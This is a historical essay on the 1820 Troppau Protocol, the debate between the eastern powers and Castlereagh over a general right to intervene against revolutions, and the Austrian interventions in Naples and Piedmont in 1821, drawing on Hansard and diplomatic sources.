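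In July 1812, while Napoleon was invading Russia, Alexander signed a treaty with the Spanish resistance that recognised the Cortes and its constitution. When the Spanish envoy in St Petersburg reminded him of this in April 1820, Alexander replied that he had acted out of admiration for Spain's fight against the French, and that he could not accept the same constitution when rebels had forced it on a king. He objected to the use of revolt to impose a constitution, a method that soldiers anywhere could copy.

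There is no comparable evidence of a plan to attack anyone. The new Spanish government barely controlled Spain. According to a British minute of 1820, printed in the UK Parliament's record of debates, its authority covered the two Castiles and part of Andalusia, while separate local authorities ran the other provinces. France had also been in turmoil when it went to war in 1792, so weakness at home did not prove peaceful intentions. Still, the allies were guessing from the French precedent, and neither Spain nor Naples had done anything to confirm the guess.

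The collapse of an ally was a danger mostly to Austria. Under a treaty of June 1815, the king of the Two Sicilies had promised to guard against uprisings and "innovations" that might cause disorder, and to put his army under Austrian command if necessary. A Neapolitan parliament might refuse to honour those promises, and its success might encourage Austria's own Italian subjects. Russia and Prussia had no such stake in Naples, so they had reason to feel threatened only if the revolution was part of something larger.

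According to Chernov, Kapodistrias wrote to Sturdza in the autumn of 1820 that a revolution became more dangerous the longer it lasted, so the allies had to act quickly. They should use force, however, only after peaceful methods had failed. He also wanted them to publish whatever they did against revolutionary governments, so that rebels in every country would see that they had no hope. If revolutions spread by example, the allies had grounds to put down even one that threatened none of its neighbours, because its defeat could discourage people elsewhere.

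## The Troppau Protocol and the case for a general right to intervene

Fearing revolution, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a preliminary protocol at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, on 19 November 1820. Under it, a state whose government came to power through a revolt could lose its place in the European alliance, and the allies could use force to bring it back. Historians call this the Troppau doctrine. The three powers soon withdrew their signatures and called the protocol a draft, but they still acted on it.

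### What Austria and Russia wanted

Austria wanted backing only for action in Naples. In a memorandum of 28 August 1820, which Wirtschafter summarises, it asked the other great powers to declare the Two Sicilies in rebellion, refuse to recognise the new government, give their diplomats there the same instructions and leave all negotiation to a conference of ambassadors in Vienna. Austria was certain of its right to act, partly because of its June 1815 treaty with Ferdinand, so it needed only moral support.

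Since March, after the revolt in Spain, Alexander had been asking the allies to agree on what they would have to do if the Spanish government failed to put the revolt down, if the king asked for help, or if the crisis dragged on until it threatened the rest of Europe. When Austria suggested a private meeting of the two emperors, he held out for a formal conference of the alliance. He also wanted a single response to Spain and Naples. Austria and Britain objected that the Spaniards, unlike the Neapolitans, had good reasons for discontent.

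The congress opened on 23 October, and only the eastern powers took decisions there. Britain sent Charles Stewart, its ambassador in Vienna and Castlereagh's brother, with orders to stay neutral, and the French diplomats also only observed. Metternich expected little from either government and told the Russian ministers, "They will speak their constitutional language."

The Troppau Protocol combined the intervention Austria wanted in Naples with the general principle Russia wanted. On 7 November, after Metternich had threatened to act alone, Alexander accepted the Austrian plan for Naples. A week later his ministers handed Metternich a memorandum very close to the final protocol. Šedivý (2023), in *Metternich's League to Preserve Peace and the Conservative Elites' Doubts*, names Kapodistrias as the principal author and finds that Metternich was basically satisfied, because the text let Austria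 suppress the revolution. The encyclopedia article *Congress of Troppau* suggests that Metternich also wanted a principle under which Austria could act for the whole alliance while Alexander kept his army at home.

### The protocol, clause by clause

Friedrich Gentz, Metternich's adviser, kept the minutes, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences has published. His *Journal des Conférences* includes, with the seventh sitting, a dispatch of 16 December in which Castlereagh goes through the protocol's provisions. Castlereagh was hostile to the protocol, so it helps to compare his account with Wirtschafter's paraphrase of the text.

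The three powers begin by presenting their meeting as a response to revolutions in several countries. They call revolution a crime and a contagion, and claim a right and a duty to stop it spreading and to repair its effects where it has succeeded. They base this claim on the treaties and do not mention the Holy Alliance declaration of 1815, although later writers have often treated the protocol as its product.

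The rule covers governments that come out of a revolt and threaten other states. It does not cover reforms that a king freely grants. But as Wirtschafter points out, the wording leaves it unclear whether a revolutionary government is a threat just by existing or only once it acts against its neighbours. Castlereagh's summary of this clause leaves out the requirement of a threat. In his reading, the rule applies whenever the allies consider the change of government "irregular or illegal".

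Such a state is excluded from the alliance *ipso facto*, by the revolution itself, although in Castlereagh's account the allies still have to declare the exclusion. He compared exclusion to outlawry. Kapodistrias had already proposed it in a letter to Sturdza on 5 October, arguing that it would make negotiation more likely to succeed. Exclusion was also convenient because the five powers had publicly promised in 1818 to respect the independence of every government, and a state outside the alliance would presumably have a weaker claim on that promise.

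The excluded state could return once it offered guarantees of legitimate order and stability, as France had done. The protocol set no test for these guarantees, so the allies would decide when a state had given enough. Meanwhile, they would refuse to recognise any change made by illegal means. Within days of the protocol's signing, Russia protested against the Netherlands' recognition of the new government in Naples.

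Before the allies could use pressure or force under the protocol, the revolution also had to endanger other countries because they were close to it. The allies would first try friendly means and turn to coercion only if those failed. Nearly every state has neighbours, so this condition was a weak limit, but it did require something more definite than disapproval. It did not require an invitation from the country's ruler, though Metternich thought one essential. Šedivý notes that in a treaty signed in Berlin in 1833, the same three powers based intervention simply on a request from a legitimate government.

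According to Castlereagh, Article 5 recognises the allies' authority to place armies of occupation in states that they think need them. The protocol provides for Austrian troops to occupy Naples temporarily in the name of the alliance. Allied diplomats, led by an Austrian, would negotiate with the king, and the allies promised to leave his territory intact. The Russian ministers compared this occupation with that of France in 1815. But France had just lost a war against the occupying powers, while the new government in Naples had not attacked anyone.

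In a supplement of the same date, the three powers agreed to invite Ferdinand to meet them before they sent troops. They hoped he could mediate between his subjects and the rest of Europe.

### Mediation and moderate institutions

The invitation reflected Russia's preference for reform in Naples, with force as a last resort. The usual picture of Troppau as a league of absolute monarchs crushing reform leaves this out. In September Alexander had approved instructions to his envoy in Naples that condemned the revolution but expressed the hope that the Neapolitan government would end it itself. The country could then have institutions "legally adapted to the particular needs of the nation". In the letter to Sturdza, Kapodistrias wanted the allies first to demand that the Neapolitans annul the acts of the revolution. The king would then give his people institutions that secured their well-being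 and independence, and the allies would propose reforms. They would send an army only if the Neapolitan government rejected these.

Kapodistrias and Nesselrode also warned Metternich that foreign troops might endanger Ferdinand's authority and even his life. On 1 December the Russian foreign ministry wrote that military intervention would show only that peace depended on coercion and would not solve the wider problem of revolution.

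The offer was narrower than it sounds, because the Neapolitans had to give up their revolution before anyone discussed what might replace it, and the replacement had to come from the king. Their foreign minister, the Duke of Campo Chiaro, had already written to other governments on 1 October that the king had established the constitution himself, with his people's support, and that no foreign power had the right to judge a regime that an independent sovereign had chosen. If he was right, the protocol did not apply to Naples, because there had been no illegal change.

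The allies held that Ferdinand had acted under compulsion, which was plausible because he had given way within days of a mutiny. But much now depended on whether a king had consented freely, and the allies intended to decide that themselves. Some of the Russian proposals were also rather menacing. Kapodistrias and Nesselrode suggested that if Neapolitan envoys came to Troppau and the talks failed, the allies should keep them with their army, in effect as hostages for the royal family's safety.

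When Metternich insisted on his military plan, the Russian ministers made little effort to change his mind. Alexander probably preferred a moderate settlement in Naples to absolute rule, but keeping the alliance together mattered more to him than either.

### From signed act to draft

The eastern powers presented the protocol to the conference on 19 November already signed, without first showing it to the British or French representatives. Stewart objected that nobody had consulted him and that three signatures on a statement of general policy looked like a separate alliance of Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg. The three powers then withdrew their signatures. In memoranda entered in the next day's proceedings, they described the protocol as a *projet*, or draft, to serve as a basis for discussion until they heard from Ferdinand, London and Paris.

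Nesselrode hoped that the British were objecting only to the form. He authorised Christoph Lieven, the Russian ambassador in London, to give Castlereagh the documents as unsigned drafts. But Castlereagh rejected the principle itself and said that no change of wording would help.

The withdrawal left the protocol with very little legal force. Other states had not agreed to it, and the powers that drafted it had said it was unfinished. But the eastern powers kept to the plan for Naples, and in mid-December Russia still hoped to develop the draft into a final protocol that every European state would be invited to join. At the same time, Wirtschafter finds that in a reply to French objections, the Russian government appeared to retreat from the protocol's boldest clause, which excluded every state that revolution had changed.

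### What the allies told other courts

The three powers announced their decisions in a circular to their diplomats abroad, which historians usually date to 8 December 1820, though Wirtschafter gives 6 December. The text soon leaked. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains an English version that Earl Grey, an opposition peer, read to the House of Lords on 25 January 1821. Grey said the senate of Hamburg was among its recipients. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, called Grey's version an incorrect copy of a real paper, so its wording may not be exact.

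In this version, the allies link the revolutions in Spain, Portugal and Naples to the war against Napoleon. They say the principles that had united them against a military despot produced by revolution "ought to act against the revolutionary power which has just developed itself". They claim a right to take general precautions against states whose reforms began in rebellion, "especially" when secret agents carry the rebellion into neighbouring countries. The word "especially" makes the export of revolution an aggravating circumstance, whereas the protocol had made danger to other states a condition for intervention.

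The rest of the circular is more reassuring. The allies say that they want no conquests and will not violate the independence of other powers. They have invited Ferdinand to Laibach as a conciliator, and they will seek their goal "either by mediation or by force". They also say that their system rests entirely on existing treaties and that they have no doubt London and Paris will agree. This expectation was at best wishful, since Stewart had already objected to the protocol. Castlereagh publicly denied both statements in his own circular, which Hansard also prints.

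Smaller governments received conflicting signals. On 23 November Kapodistrias told Russia's envoy in Turin to assure the Sardinian court that the Troppau decisions applied only to the Two Sicilies. The allies had indeed ordered action nowhere else. But four days earlier they had signed a rule with no such limit, and a few weeks later they told all of Europe about general precautions.

### Duty and convenience

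Kapodistrias had prepared the legal argument before the congress opened. In a memorandum of 17 October, he wrote that the five powers agreed on the need to oppose revolution but were following two policies. Under the "policy of convenience", which he attributed to Britain, the treaties required the allies to act against revolution only in France. The "policy of duty", which rested on the spirit of the Paris treaties of 1815 and the agreements of 1818, required all five powers to act wherever revolution threatened the order their alliance had established. Kapodistrias read the paper to Alexander, who did not formally approve it, but Russian diplomats used much the same argument for the rest of the year.

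Reading a treaty by its spirit is a respectable method. It means asking why the parties made a promise and whether the same reason applies to a case they did not mention. The allies had promised to confer about a revolution in France because it might wreck the peace of Europe. If a revolution in Naples might do that too, the reason for the promise applied there, even though the promise mentioned only France.

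But the text named France because the parties had bargained over that limit. Castlereagh had refused a wider commitment in 1815 and again in 1818, and his refusals were as much part of the agreement as Alexander's hopes. Kapodistrias's labels were unfair for the same reason, since a government that keeps to what it signed and what its parliament approved can also say that it is doing its duty.

The Russians knew that the wording of the treaties did not support them. Nesselrode conceded to Lieven on 24 November that allied policy followed from the essence of the treaties and not from their letter, and he wrote of a "virtual obligation" to protect the peace wherever revolution threatened it. Wirtschafter links this reasoning to Russian legal practice, in which officials put the spirit of a law above its wording. Britain's ministers could not easily depart from the wording of their treaties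 because they had to defend it in Parliament.

In December Russia rejected a new treaty that Austria had proposed during the congress to guarantee legitimate rulers and the basic institutions of their states, although Russia had wanted much the same in 1818. Russia sensibly objected that governments with parliaments would not sign and would then fear those that did. But it also argued that the existing treaties must already contain such a guarantee, because otherwise the allies could not lawfully have decided to act in Naples. This argument was circular, because it treated the decision as proof of the right to make it. Kapodistrias had made a better suggestion in October, that the allies sign a new treaty for the new danger, as they had done in March 1815 when Napoleon escaped from Elba. The allies would then have admitted that the old treaties did not cover it.

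### The case for a general right

The eastern powers' case did not depend entirely on the treaties. They never set it out as a formal argument, but its strongest form has four premises.

1. Revolution leads to war. The French Revolution had ended in military dictatorship and more than twenty years of fighting.
2. The peace settlement is a single whole. Every state's security rested on the same group of treaties, so a breach in one place weakened all of them. The Russian government spoke of one Europe, united politically, morally and by Christianity.
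3. Waiting makes the danger worse. The allies had done nothing about Spain, and within months there was a revolution in Naples. Russian diplomats also warned that people could become attached to a new regime faster than governments could negotiate.
4. Joint action restrains selfish action. Austria was ready to enter Naples in any case. If it did so for the alliance, it would have to respect the kingdom's borders and share the settlement with others.

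The eastern powers concluded from these premises that the allies should act together and early against any revolution that threatened other states.

The fourth premise is the most persuasive. In a memoir of November 1820, which Cresson (1922) prints in English in *The Holy Alliance*, Russia wanted Austria to act in Italy as "a mandatory of the European Powers", or their agent. Austria would then have to account for what it did. But this arrangement works only if the other powers are prepared to refuse Austria something. Prussia had already given Austria full powers as the sole guardian of Italy's interests, and Britain and France were only observing, so any restraint had to come from Russia.

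The third premise, that allied action in Spain would have prevented the revolution in Naples, is weaker because it is a guess. An invasion might just as easily have provoked more revolts.

Neither premise extends the argument from France to every other state. The second explains why all the allies should care about a threat to the settlement, but does not show that a constitution in Naples was one. The first could show this only if it held as a general law about revolutions. If revolutions in general lead to war, the allies named France in 1815 only because the revolution had happened there, and at Troppau they extended the alliance's existing purpose to more states. If the wars came from something particular to France, such as its size, its army or its enemies in 1792, the allies widened that purpose at Troppau. The protocol also replaced a promise to confer about revolution with a right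 of coercion and occupation, a change that even a perfect analogy between Naples and France would not justify.

The evidence for the general law was thin, since it came from one country. Alexander had no fixed objection to the United States, which had also begun in revolution. According to Cresson, he had tried to persuade its government to join the Holy Alliance.

The eastern powers could answer that even a peaceful revolution might lead to war by its example, if imitators took over a state strong enough to conquer its neighbours. Alexander came to think this had already happened. In July 1825, a few months before he died, he told the French minister that recognising the independence of the United States had "led directly to the French Revolution". This version of the first premise is harder to refute, because a peaceful revolution no longer counts against it. It also removes any limit on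 the right to intervene, since no revolution would be too small or too far away to justify intervention.

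## Castlereagh's case against intervening on general principle

Castlereagh accepted that a state might sometimes be right to intervene against a revolution abroad, but he objected to an alliance making this a standing rule for revolutions in general. He gave his reasons in a State Paper of 5 May 1820, after the revolution in Spain, and in a dispatch of 16 December 1820, which answered the Troppau Protocol. In both he treated intervention as self-defence, which a state could use only against a particular and evident danger.

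### The State Paper of May 1820

The State Paper was Britain's reply to Alexander, who had asked the allies to agree on what to do about Spain. Castlereagh in effect advised waiting. He wanted the cabinets to consult in confidence and the sovereigns not to meet, because a congress would alarm the Spaniards. He enclosed a memorandum by the Duke of Wellington, who had commanded the British army in Spain and thought the Spanish less willing than any other people in Europe to tolerate foreign interference. Even suspected interference, especially by France, might endanger Ferdinand VII.

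Hansard's *Confidential Minute of Viscount Castlereagh on the Affairs of Spain* contains the parts of Castlereagh's paper that the government published in 1823. Castlereagh disliked the revolution. He called the example of an army in revolt "fearful" and complained that the new constitution left hardly the semblance of a monarchy. But he saw no prospect of Spanish armies attacking other countries, and he argued that no country of Spain's size was less likely to pose the "direct and imminent danger" that, in Britain's view, alone justified interference. The allies, he wrote, had united to free the continent from French military rule and had undertaken after their victory to protect the territorial settlement, but they had never meant to form "an union for the government of the world".

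When the government published the paper in 1823, it left out much of the text, including a passage on what the allies had agreed to guard against. In that passage, Castlereagh concedes that the treaty of 1815 named revolutionary power in France as a danger. But he says the allies feared that power in its military form, as it existed inside France, more than the democratic ideas that were already common across Europe. On this reading, the alliance's original purpose would have covered a revolutionary Naples that sent an army against its neighbours, but an alliance that acted against a Neapolitan parliament had taken on a new purpose.

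Near the end of the paper, Castlereagh promises that Britain will be "found in our place when actual danger menaces the system of Europe", but will not act on "abstract and speculative principles of precaution". A principle was abstract if it covered revolutions as a class, whatever a particular one had done, and speculative if the danger depended on later events that might never happen. Elsewhere in the paper he accepts that a government may infer a coming attack from many signs short of visible preparations. But the danger still had to be an attack, and he found no sign of one in Spain.

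He explains this refusal by saying that ministers had never described the alliance to Parliament as a general precaution against revolution, and that Parliament would not have approved one. Ministers would be breaking faith if they now let their allies change the meaning of the treaty.

Castlereagh also thought that remote dangers would divide the allies, because all of them might want to prevent such dangers but not all could join in. Alexander could send an army wherever he liked, subject only to practical difficulties. The British king had to get his means from Parliament, and the British public disliked Ferdinand VII too much to fight for him. If the allies kept giving advice that they would not back with force, others would soon ignore it.

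Aleksandr Obreskov, a counsellor at the Russian mission in Vienna, had made a related point in a memorandum of February 1820, which Wirtschafter summarises. He thought alliances lasted only where their members had common interests, and that the Quadruple Alliance, having dealt with France, now rested on abstract principles. He wanted Russia to ally with France instead, but Alexander kept to the existing alliance.

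### The objections to the Troppau Protocol

By December the eastern powers had put their general principle in writing, so Castlereagh could attack its provisions. Stewart read a British note to the conference on 19 December. Ten days later, after the congress had broken up, he gave Metternich a copy of the longer dispatch of 16 December. Both documents are with the minutes Gentz kept.

In the note, the British government accepts that every power has a right to interfere in self-defence, but only against "some evident practical danger" which that power can infer from the circumstances of the case. A promise to intervene made beforehand could not meet this test, because the circumstances did not yet exist.

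The eastern powers had modelled their plan for Naples on the treatment of France in 1815. Castlereagh replied that France had been a special case. The allies had just marched into France for the second time, they had justified their precautions solely by that emergency, and the French had made peace knowing about the alliance against them. He saw no way to extend this precedent to a right to watch over all Europe, including states that had fought on the allied side.

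That refutes the comparison between the two occupations, but it is weaker against the claim that revolutions in general lead to war. Castlereagh answered this claim mainly by observing that the recent revolutions had shown none of the military energy of the French one. He was right about 1820, but an observer could have said much the same of France in 1790, two years before it went to war.

He also pointed out that the treaty of 1815 required the allies only to deliberate about a revolution in France, while the protocol let them occupy any other state that had one. The protocol would therefore have given them more power over friendly countries than over France, the one country they had formed the alliance to restrain.

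Castlereagh's most effective objection was that if the five powers claimed a right to intervene on principle, it had to apply among themselves too. He asked whether they were ready to open their territories to one another's armies when "not the Party receiving aid, but the Party administering" it would judge the need. He doubted that any great monarchy would like the idea. Britain's king could not legally bring in foreign troops without Parliament's consent, even if he wanted them. Castlereagh wrote that if the king accepted the principle, he might weaken his own title to the throne unless the minister who had advised him was punished.

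Sir James Mackintosh, an opposition MP, put this more vividly in the Commons on 21 February 1821. In the speech, printed in Hansard's *Naples conduct of the allied powers*, he imagined Cossacks and Croats camping in Hyde Park to protect the House's free deliberations. He also said that a coalition like the one against Naples might have prevented the revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with his daughter Mary and her husband William. Such a coalition, he said, could have found equally good pretexts in "impious daughters" and a mutinous army.

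In practice, nobody was going to invade Britain. Hansard records an MP saying in March 1821 that a leading minister at Troppau had talked of treating England like Naples if the opposition took office, but this was hearsay. Russia made a small gesture towards reciprocity in a memorandum of 17 December, proposing that the allies tell one another about reforms of their own institutions, but this was far less than letting in an ally's army. If the rule could never apply to the five powers, it only gave them authority over everyone else.

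Castlereagh then asked what would happen to states that did not join. The members of the German Confederation had accepted something like the protocol among themselves, since they could jointly put down an uprising in any member state. But they had all consented, and they acted through their Diet and with their common forces, not at the discretion of the strongest members. The rest of Europe had made no such agreement. Joining might also be dangerous, because a king who signed would seem to be relying on foreign armies against his own people. Castlereagh thought that the king of Spain would be risking his life by signing.

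The Russian government raised the same difficulty at almost the same time. According to Wirtschafter, in a memorandum of 17 December on Austria's proposed treaty of guarantee, it asked whether the signatories could intervene in a state that had not signed. It concluded that they could never do so morally, because they would have to use force. In the case of Naples, Russia fell back on its argument that the existing treaties already contained the guarantee, a reading that many of the states that had accepted those treaties would not have expected.

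Castlereagh also repeated his 1818 objection to protecting rulers no matter how badly they governed. He argued that the allies would become "armed Guardians of all Thrones" unless they judged how each ruler used his power, which would end that ruler's independence. Russia's plan to propose reforms in Naples, however well meant, supports Castlereagh's point that protecting a ruler leads to supervising him.

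Castlereagh refused, on Britain's behalf, the "Moral Responsibility of administering a General European Police". In 1820 "police" could mean keeping public order in general, as well as a force of constables. If the alliance took charge of order inside every state, Britain would share responsibility for each intervention, including any it had opposed. Castlereagh foresaw a kind of general government in Europe, directed by the great powers, under which the smaller states would lose the habit of acting for themselves.

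He also expected the protocol to increase the danger it was supposed to remove. States that felt threatened might form "Counter-Alliances". Countries that had recently gained constitutions might arm, distrust their kings and turn republican, and so acquire the warlike spirit they had lacked. There was a precedent in the summer of 1792, when the commander of an invading Prussian and Austrian army threatened Paris with destruction and the Parisians overthrew their king soon afterwards.

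The eastern powers hoped that a public declaration would discourage conspirators everywhere. Castlereagh thought that action in Naples would discourage them more than any document, and that the powers could explain that action in ordinary diplomatic notes that dealt only with Naples.

In place of the protocol, Castlereagh proposed that a power planning to intervene should first explain its intentions and motives to its allies, so that they could be sure it was not after territory. The allies would not vote on whether it should go ahead, because that decision belonged "exclusively" to the state or states in danger.

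### The circular of January 1821

Castlereagh wanted to keep the argument private. He told Lieven, the Russian ambassador, that Britain would not disavow the protocol as long as it did not become public. But the eastern powers' circular leaked, including their statement that they expected British consent. So Castlereagh sent a circular to British missions abroad on 19 January 1821 and laid it before the Commons in early February. Hansard's *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts* gives the full text.

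The circular is shorter and milder than the December dispatch, and does not mention counter-alliances, armed guardians or a European police. Castlereagh says the proposed system would break Britain's fundamental laws if the powers applied it to one another, and would be unsafe as international law in any case. He argues that the present monarchs might mean well, but "less beneficent monarchs" could use the same principles to interfere far more often. The allies could acquire such powers only by placing themselves above other states or by drawing those states into a European federation, which he expects would be unwieldy and ineffective. He also protests against the allies' reading of the treaties.

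On Naples, Castlereagh repeats that Austria and the Italian states may see the matter differently from Britain, and asks only for an assurance that they do not want territory. But he defines the right of self-defence more loosely than the note read at Troppau, which required an evident practical danger. The circular allows a state to interfere when another's internal affairs seriously endanger its "immediate security or essential interests". Almost any great power could find an essential interest in how its neighbour was governed, and Austria certainly could in Naples. He ends by telling British diplomats to praise the purity of the allies' intentions and say that the alliance is as cordial as ever on every other subject.

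The opposition found this disclaimer much too polite. In a Lords debate on 19 February, recorded in Hansard, one peer called it "cold and feeble". Two days later, Mackintosh asked why the eastern powers had expected British consent at all. He argued that either Castlereagh had encouraged them or they had published a falsehood, and he asked to see the correspondence to find out which. Castlereagh declined to disclose negotiations that were still in progress.

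Lieven reported that Castlereagh and Wellington had expressed support in private. The eastern powers may simply have mistaken the two men's sympathy with their aims for agreement with their principle.

### Replies to Castlereagh

The most serious reply to Castlereagh is that waiting until a danger is evident makes sense only if a government can still deal with it by then. The allies had fought France for more than twenty years, so they had reason to doubt that it could.

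Suppose a general war would be 100 times as bad for a government as an early intervention. A government that considers only these two harms should intervene to remove a 2 per cent risk of war, even though there would have been no war in 49 out of 50 such cases. Those who want an AI regime to act early sometimes reason this way. The calculation leaves out the harm to people in the invaded country, which occurs in all 50 cases.

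Castlereagh's papers contain two answers. One is that intervention may raise the risk of war by frightening and radicalising the country concerned. The other is that waiting carried little risk in 1820. According to the State Paper, the French army was barely large enough for its duties at home and the Spanish army was weaker still, while the other powers, especially Russia, had perhaps never been better armed. The allies could therefore expect to defeat a revolutionary government if it turned aggressive.

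This second answer is strong, but it depends on the military balance of that year. It would fail against a danger that grew faster than the allies could respond, and Castlereagh's sentence about speculative precaution makes no exception for such a danger.

Castlereagh's alternative also left strong states to judge their own cases. If the threatened state alone decides when to intervene, Austria decides how much danger it faces from Naples. Mackintosh pointed out that the Neapolitans had committed no direct offence and infringed no other state's rights. Under the protocol, Austria would at least have had to act in the name of others and negotiate alongside them. Castlereagh relied instead on the balance of power, telling the Commons that Russia and France would oppose Austria if it tried to take Neapolitan territory. This checked conquest but did nothing to stop Austria from abolishing the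 Neapolitan constitution.

Britain did nothing to stop the intervention in Naples either. The government declared strict neutrality, provided that the royal family came to no harm, and said that it neither wished nor had the right to oppose the allies' decision. But in the same note it described the revolution as the work of a secret sect and mutinous soldiers against "a mild and paternal Government". It also followed Austria and Russia in refusing to receive the new Neapolitan envoy, and it claimed a duty to watch over how long the occupation lasted, although it would take no part in it.

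Castlereagh was at least consistent, because he had always held that a state in danger could act for itself. When Mackintosh attacked him for standing aside, Castlereagh replied that the opposition had spent years demanding a smaller army and could not now ask Britain to "dictate moral lessons to Europe".

Restraint was easy for Britain, an island a long way from Naples, whose ministers could always point to Parliament when they did not want to fight. Castlereagh was less patient where British security was at stake. In an unpublished part of the State Paper, he says that Britain might act more promptly to keep the Low Countries, the barrier against France, from falling into French hands, whether by conquest or through an insurrection. So he was prepared to treat an internal upheaval as a threat before it happened, if it was close enough to home. He could defend this as a particular case rather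 than a general rule. Metternich could say the same about Naples, which is largely why Castlereagh let him go ahead.

### How the predictions turned out

Castlereagh was right that the principle would lead to more interference than its proponents had announced. Despite Kapodistrias's assurance to the Sardinian court, Austrian troops were in Piedmont by the spring of 1821, and a French army entered Spain in 1823.

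A counter-alliance did not form until 1834, when Britain and France joined with the constitutional governments of Spain and Portugal, partly in response to the eastern powers' renewed cooperation. By then smaller states were also losing confidence in the European order. Šedivý finds that in the 1830s and 1840s even conservative rulers and diplomats came to doubt that it could protect the sovereignty of small countries. But he attributes their mistrust to law-breaking and abuses of power in those decades, so the Troppau doctrine can explain only part of it.

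The prediction that threatened states would become warlike was mostly wrong. Naples declared war in February 1821, but the Austrians occupied the city on 23 March and no broad popular rising followed. In 1823 the French defeated Spain within months, although Wellington had warned that it would be hard to subdue. The kings of Naples and Spain both survived. Spanish politics did become more radical in 1822, but a failed revolt by the king's own guards was a major reason.

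Castlereagh's doubts about what would follow a successful invasion were better founded. In the State Paper he had asked how, once the foreign armies had left, a country could govern itself without soon becoming a danger again. Austrian troops stayed in Naples until 1827 and French troops stayed in Spain until 1828, and Naples had another revolution in 1848.

Castlereagh had also predicted that the protocol would cause more misrule and more revolutions in the long run than leaving each case to the states most concerned. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows how many revolutions there would have been otherwise. The general government of Europe that he feared never came about, partly because Britain refused to join it. In April 1823, according to Hansard, his successor, George Canning, told the Commons that he had found the principle of non-interference in the State Paper, "with all the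 qualifications properly belonging to it", and had not invented it himself.

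## Intervention at a ruler's request in Naples and Piedmont, 1821

Austrian troops fought in Naples and Piedmont in the spring of 1821 at the request of both countries' kings. The requests gave Austria a better answer to Castlereagh than the Troppau doctrine did. If a government may invite a foreign army into its country, the army does not violate that country's independence, and nobody has to prove that revolutions in general are dangerous. But a revolution is usually a quarrel about who the lawful government is, and this consent rule works only if somebody has already decided that.

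### From the oath to Laibach

King Ferdinand had reason to be afraid when he accepted the Spanish constitution in July 1820. According to *Il Parlamento Nazionale Napoletano per gli anni 1820 e 1821*, a collection of documents on the Neapolitan parliament, a regiment at Foggia had joined the rebels, Apulia and Molise had taken up arms, and armed patrols were going round the capital. General Nunziante reported that his soldiers were hostile. He told the king that the whole people wanted the constitution and resistance would be useless, and begged him to grant it. Ferdinand swore to it on 13 July and left the government to his son Francesco, Duke of Calabria.

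The eastern powers' invitation to Laibach was supposed to restore the king's freedom of action, but it came with the threat of a war that they themselves would start. Wirtschafter quotes from the orders to Gustav Stackelberg, the Russian envoy in Naples, who was to persuade the king that he could save his country from revolution and war only by going.

The Neapolitans let Ferdinand leave for the congress at Laibach, a small Austrian provincial capital, on the understanding that he would defend the constitution. The guests there, who included the emperors of Austria and Russia, numbered some 630, according to *lj case 1821 congress of ljubljana* (2026), a legal history of the congress. After he arrived, Ferdinand disowned the constitution and asked the allies to restore his authority.

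The allies then spent some weeks making this look like mediation. They refused to deal with the constitutional government's representative, so Ferdinand summoned the Duke of Gallo as his own. On 30 January they told Gallo what to take back to Naples, including a letter from the king to his son Francesco denouncing every political change since 2 July. The envoys of Austria, France, Prussia and Russia would tell Francesco that their governments agreed with it. The allies would demand no war contribution if the Neapolitans submitted, but would use force if they resisted. Ferdinand also issued a proclamation from Laibach about the allied army's advance into his kingdom, catalogued as *Ferdinando I. per la grazia di dio re*.

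### The war and the occupation

An Austrian army of 35,000 crossed the Po on 4 February. Naples declared war on 13 February, and Francesco, the heir governing in the king's place, pledged his loyalty to the constitution. He and the king were now formally on opposite sides, as the Russian adviser Aleksandr Sturdza had feared. The Austrians destroyed the Neapolitan army at Rieti on 7 March and occupied the capital on 23 March.

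The allies had planned the occupation before the fighting began. On 2 February they approved Metternich's proposal for an army to assist the king for three years, under rules modelled on the occupation of France. They would review the kingdom's condition in 1822. They also promised Ferdinand financial help, mainly by guaranteeing loans, which suggests they expected his kingdom to borrow to pay for its own occupation.

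Ferdinand had come to Laibach to recover his freedom of action, but he now submitted his country's institutions to foreign governments for approval. On 20 February his representative presented a plan to replace the constitution with separate administrations in Naples and Sicily. Each would have a consultative body to debate laws before the king enacted them, but no one could block a law. Provincial councils would divide up the taxes. Within two days, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia, Modena, the Papal States, Sardinia and Tuscany had endorsed these principles.

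### The treaty of June 1815

Austria also had a claim on Naples that predated the revolution, because Ferdinand had promised in the treaty of 12 June 1815 to guard against innovations and lend Austria his army. The treaty also required each ruler to respect the other's territory and allowed Francis I of Austria to station 25,000 troops in his own Italian provinces.

This treaty is stronger evidence of consent than the request at Laibach in that Ferdinand signed it five years before any mutiny. He was hardly independent in 1815 either, since an Austrian army had just won Naples back for him from Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law. A constitution that soldiers had forced on the king was plainly an innovation, so Austria could say that he had broken the treaty by accepting it. It is harder to justify an invasion on that basis, because in the terms Wirtschafter describes, the king promised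 Austria the use of his army but nothing clearly allowed Austria to fight it.

The Russian foreign ministry disliked this justification because it thought a private treaty between two rulers lacked the authority to reconcile the peoples of Italy with the other powers. In practice, the allies cited the private treaty and the general treaties together. Their public declaration against Naples added another argument, which a peer attacked in the House of Lords on 2 March (Hansard, *HL Deb 02 March 1821 vol 4 cc1039-65*). He complained that the allies had used the existence of a sect "dangerous to the repose of Italy" as grounds for attacking an independent kingdom. Austria had so many justifications that it did not strictly need any one of them, including the king's request.

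### Piedmont

The rising in Piedmont began on 9 and 10 March, days after the battle of Rieti. King Victor Emmanuel I abdicated in favour of his brother, Charles Felix, who was in Modena. A young cousin, Charles Albert, acted as regent and accepted the Spanish constitution, but Charles Felix repudiated it and asked for Austrian help. Wirtschafter writes that Charles Felix fled to Laibach to appeal to the allies, while Šedivý writes that the request went directly to Vienna. Austrian troops and Piedmontese loyal to the new king defeated the constitutional forces at Novara on 8 April.

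The consent rule fits Piedmont better than Naples. Charles Felix had never sworn to the constitution, and he asked for help without the allies having to bring him to a congress first. But Piedmont also shows how easily a request can extend an intervention. Austrian troops were fighting there less than five months after Kapodistrias's assurance to the Sardinian court, and the allies justified the intervention afterwards.

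### Which changes the allies would accept

The eastern powers gave that justification on 12 May 1821, as the monarchs were leaving Laibach, when they published a declaration on Naples and Piedmont and sent it to their diplomats with a circular. James Stuart Wortley, an MP, read part of the circular to the Commons in the debate printed as Hansard's *HC Deb 21 June 1821 vol 5 cc1254-60*. In the circular, the allies state that useful or necessary changes in a state "ought only to emanate from the free will" and considered judgment of those whom God has made responsible for power. They promise to respect the independence of every legitimate power, but regard reforms carried out by revolt as "legally null".

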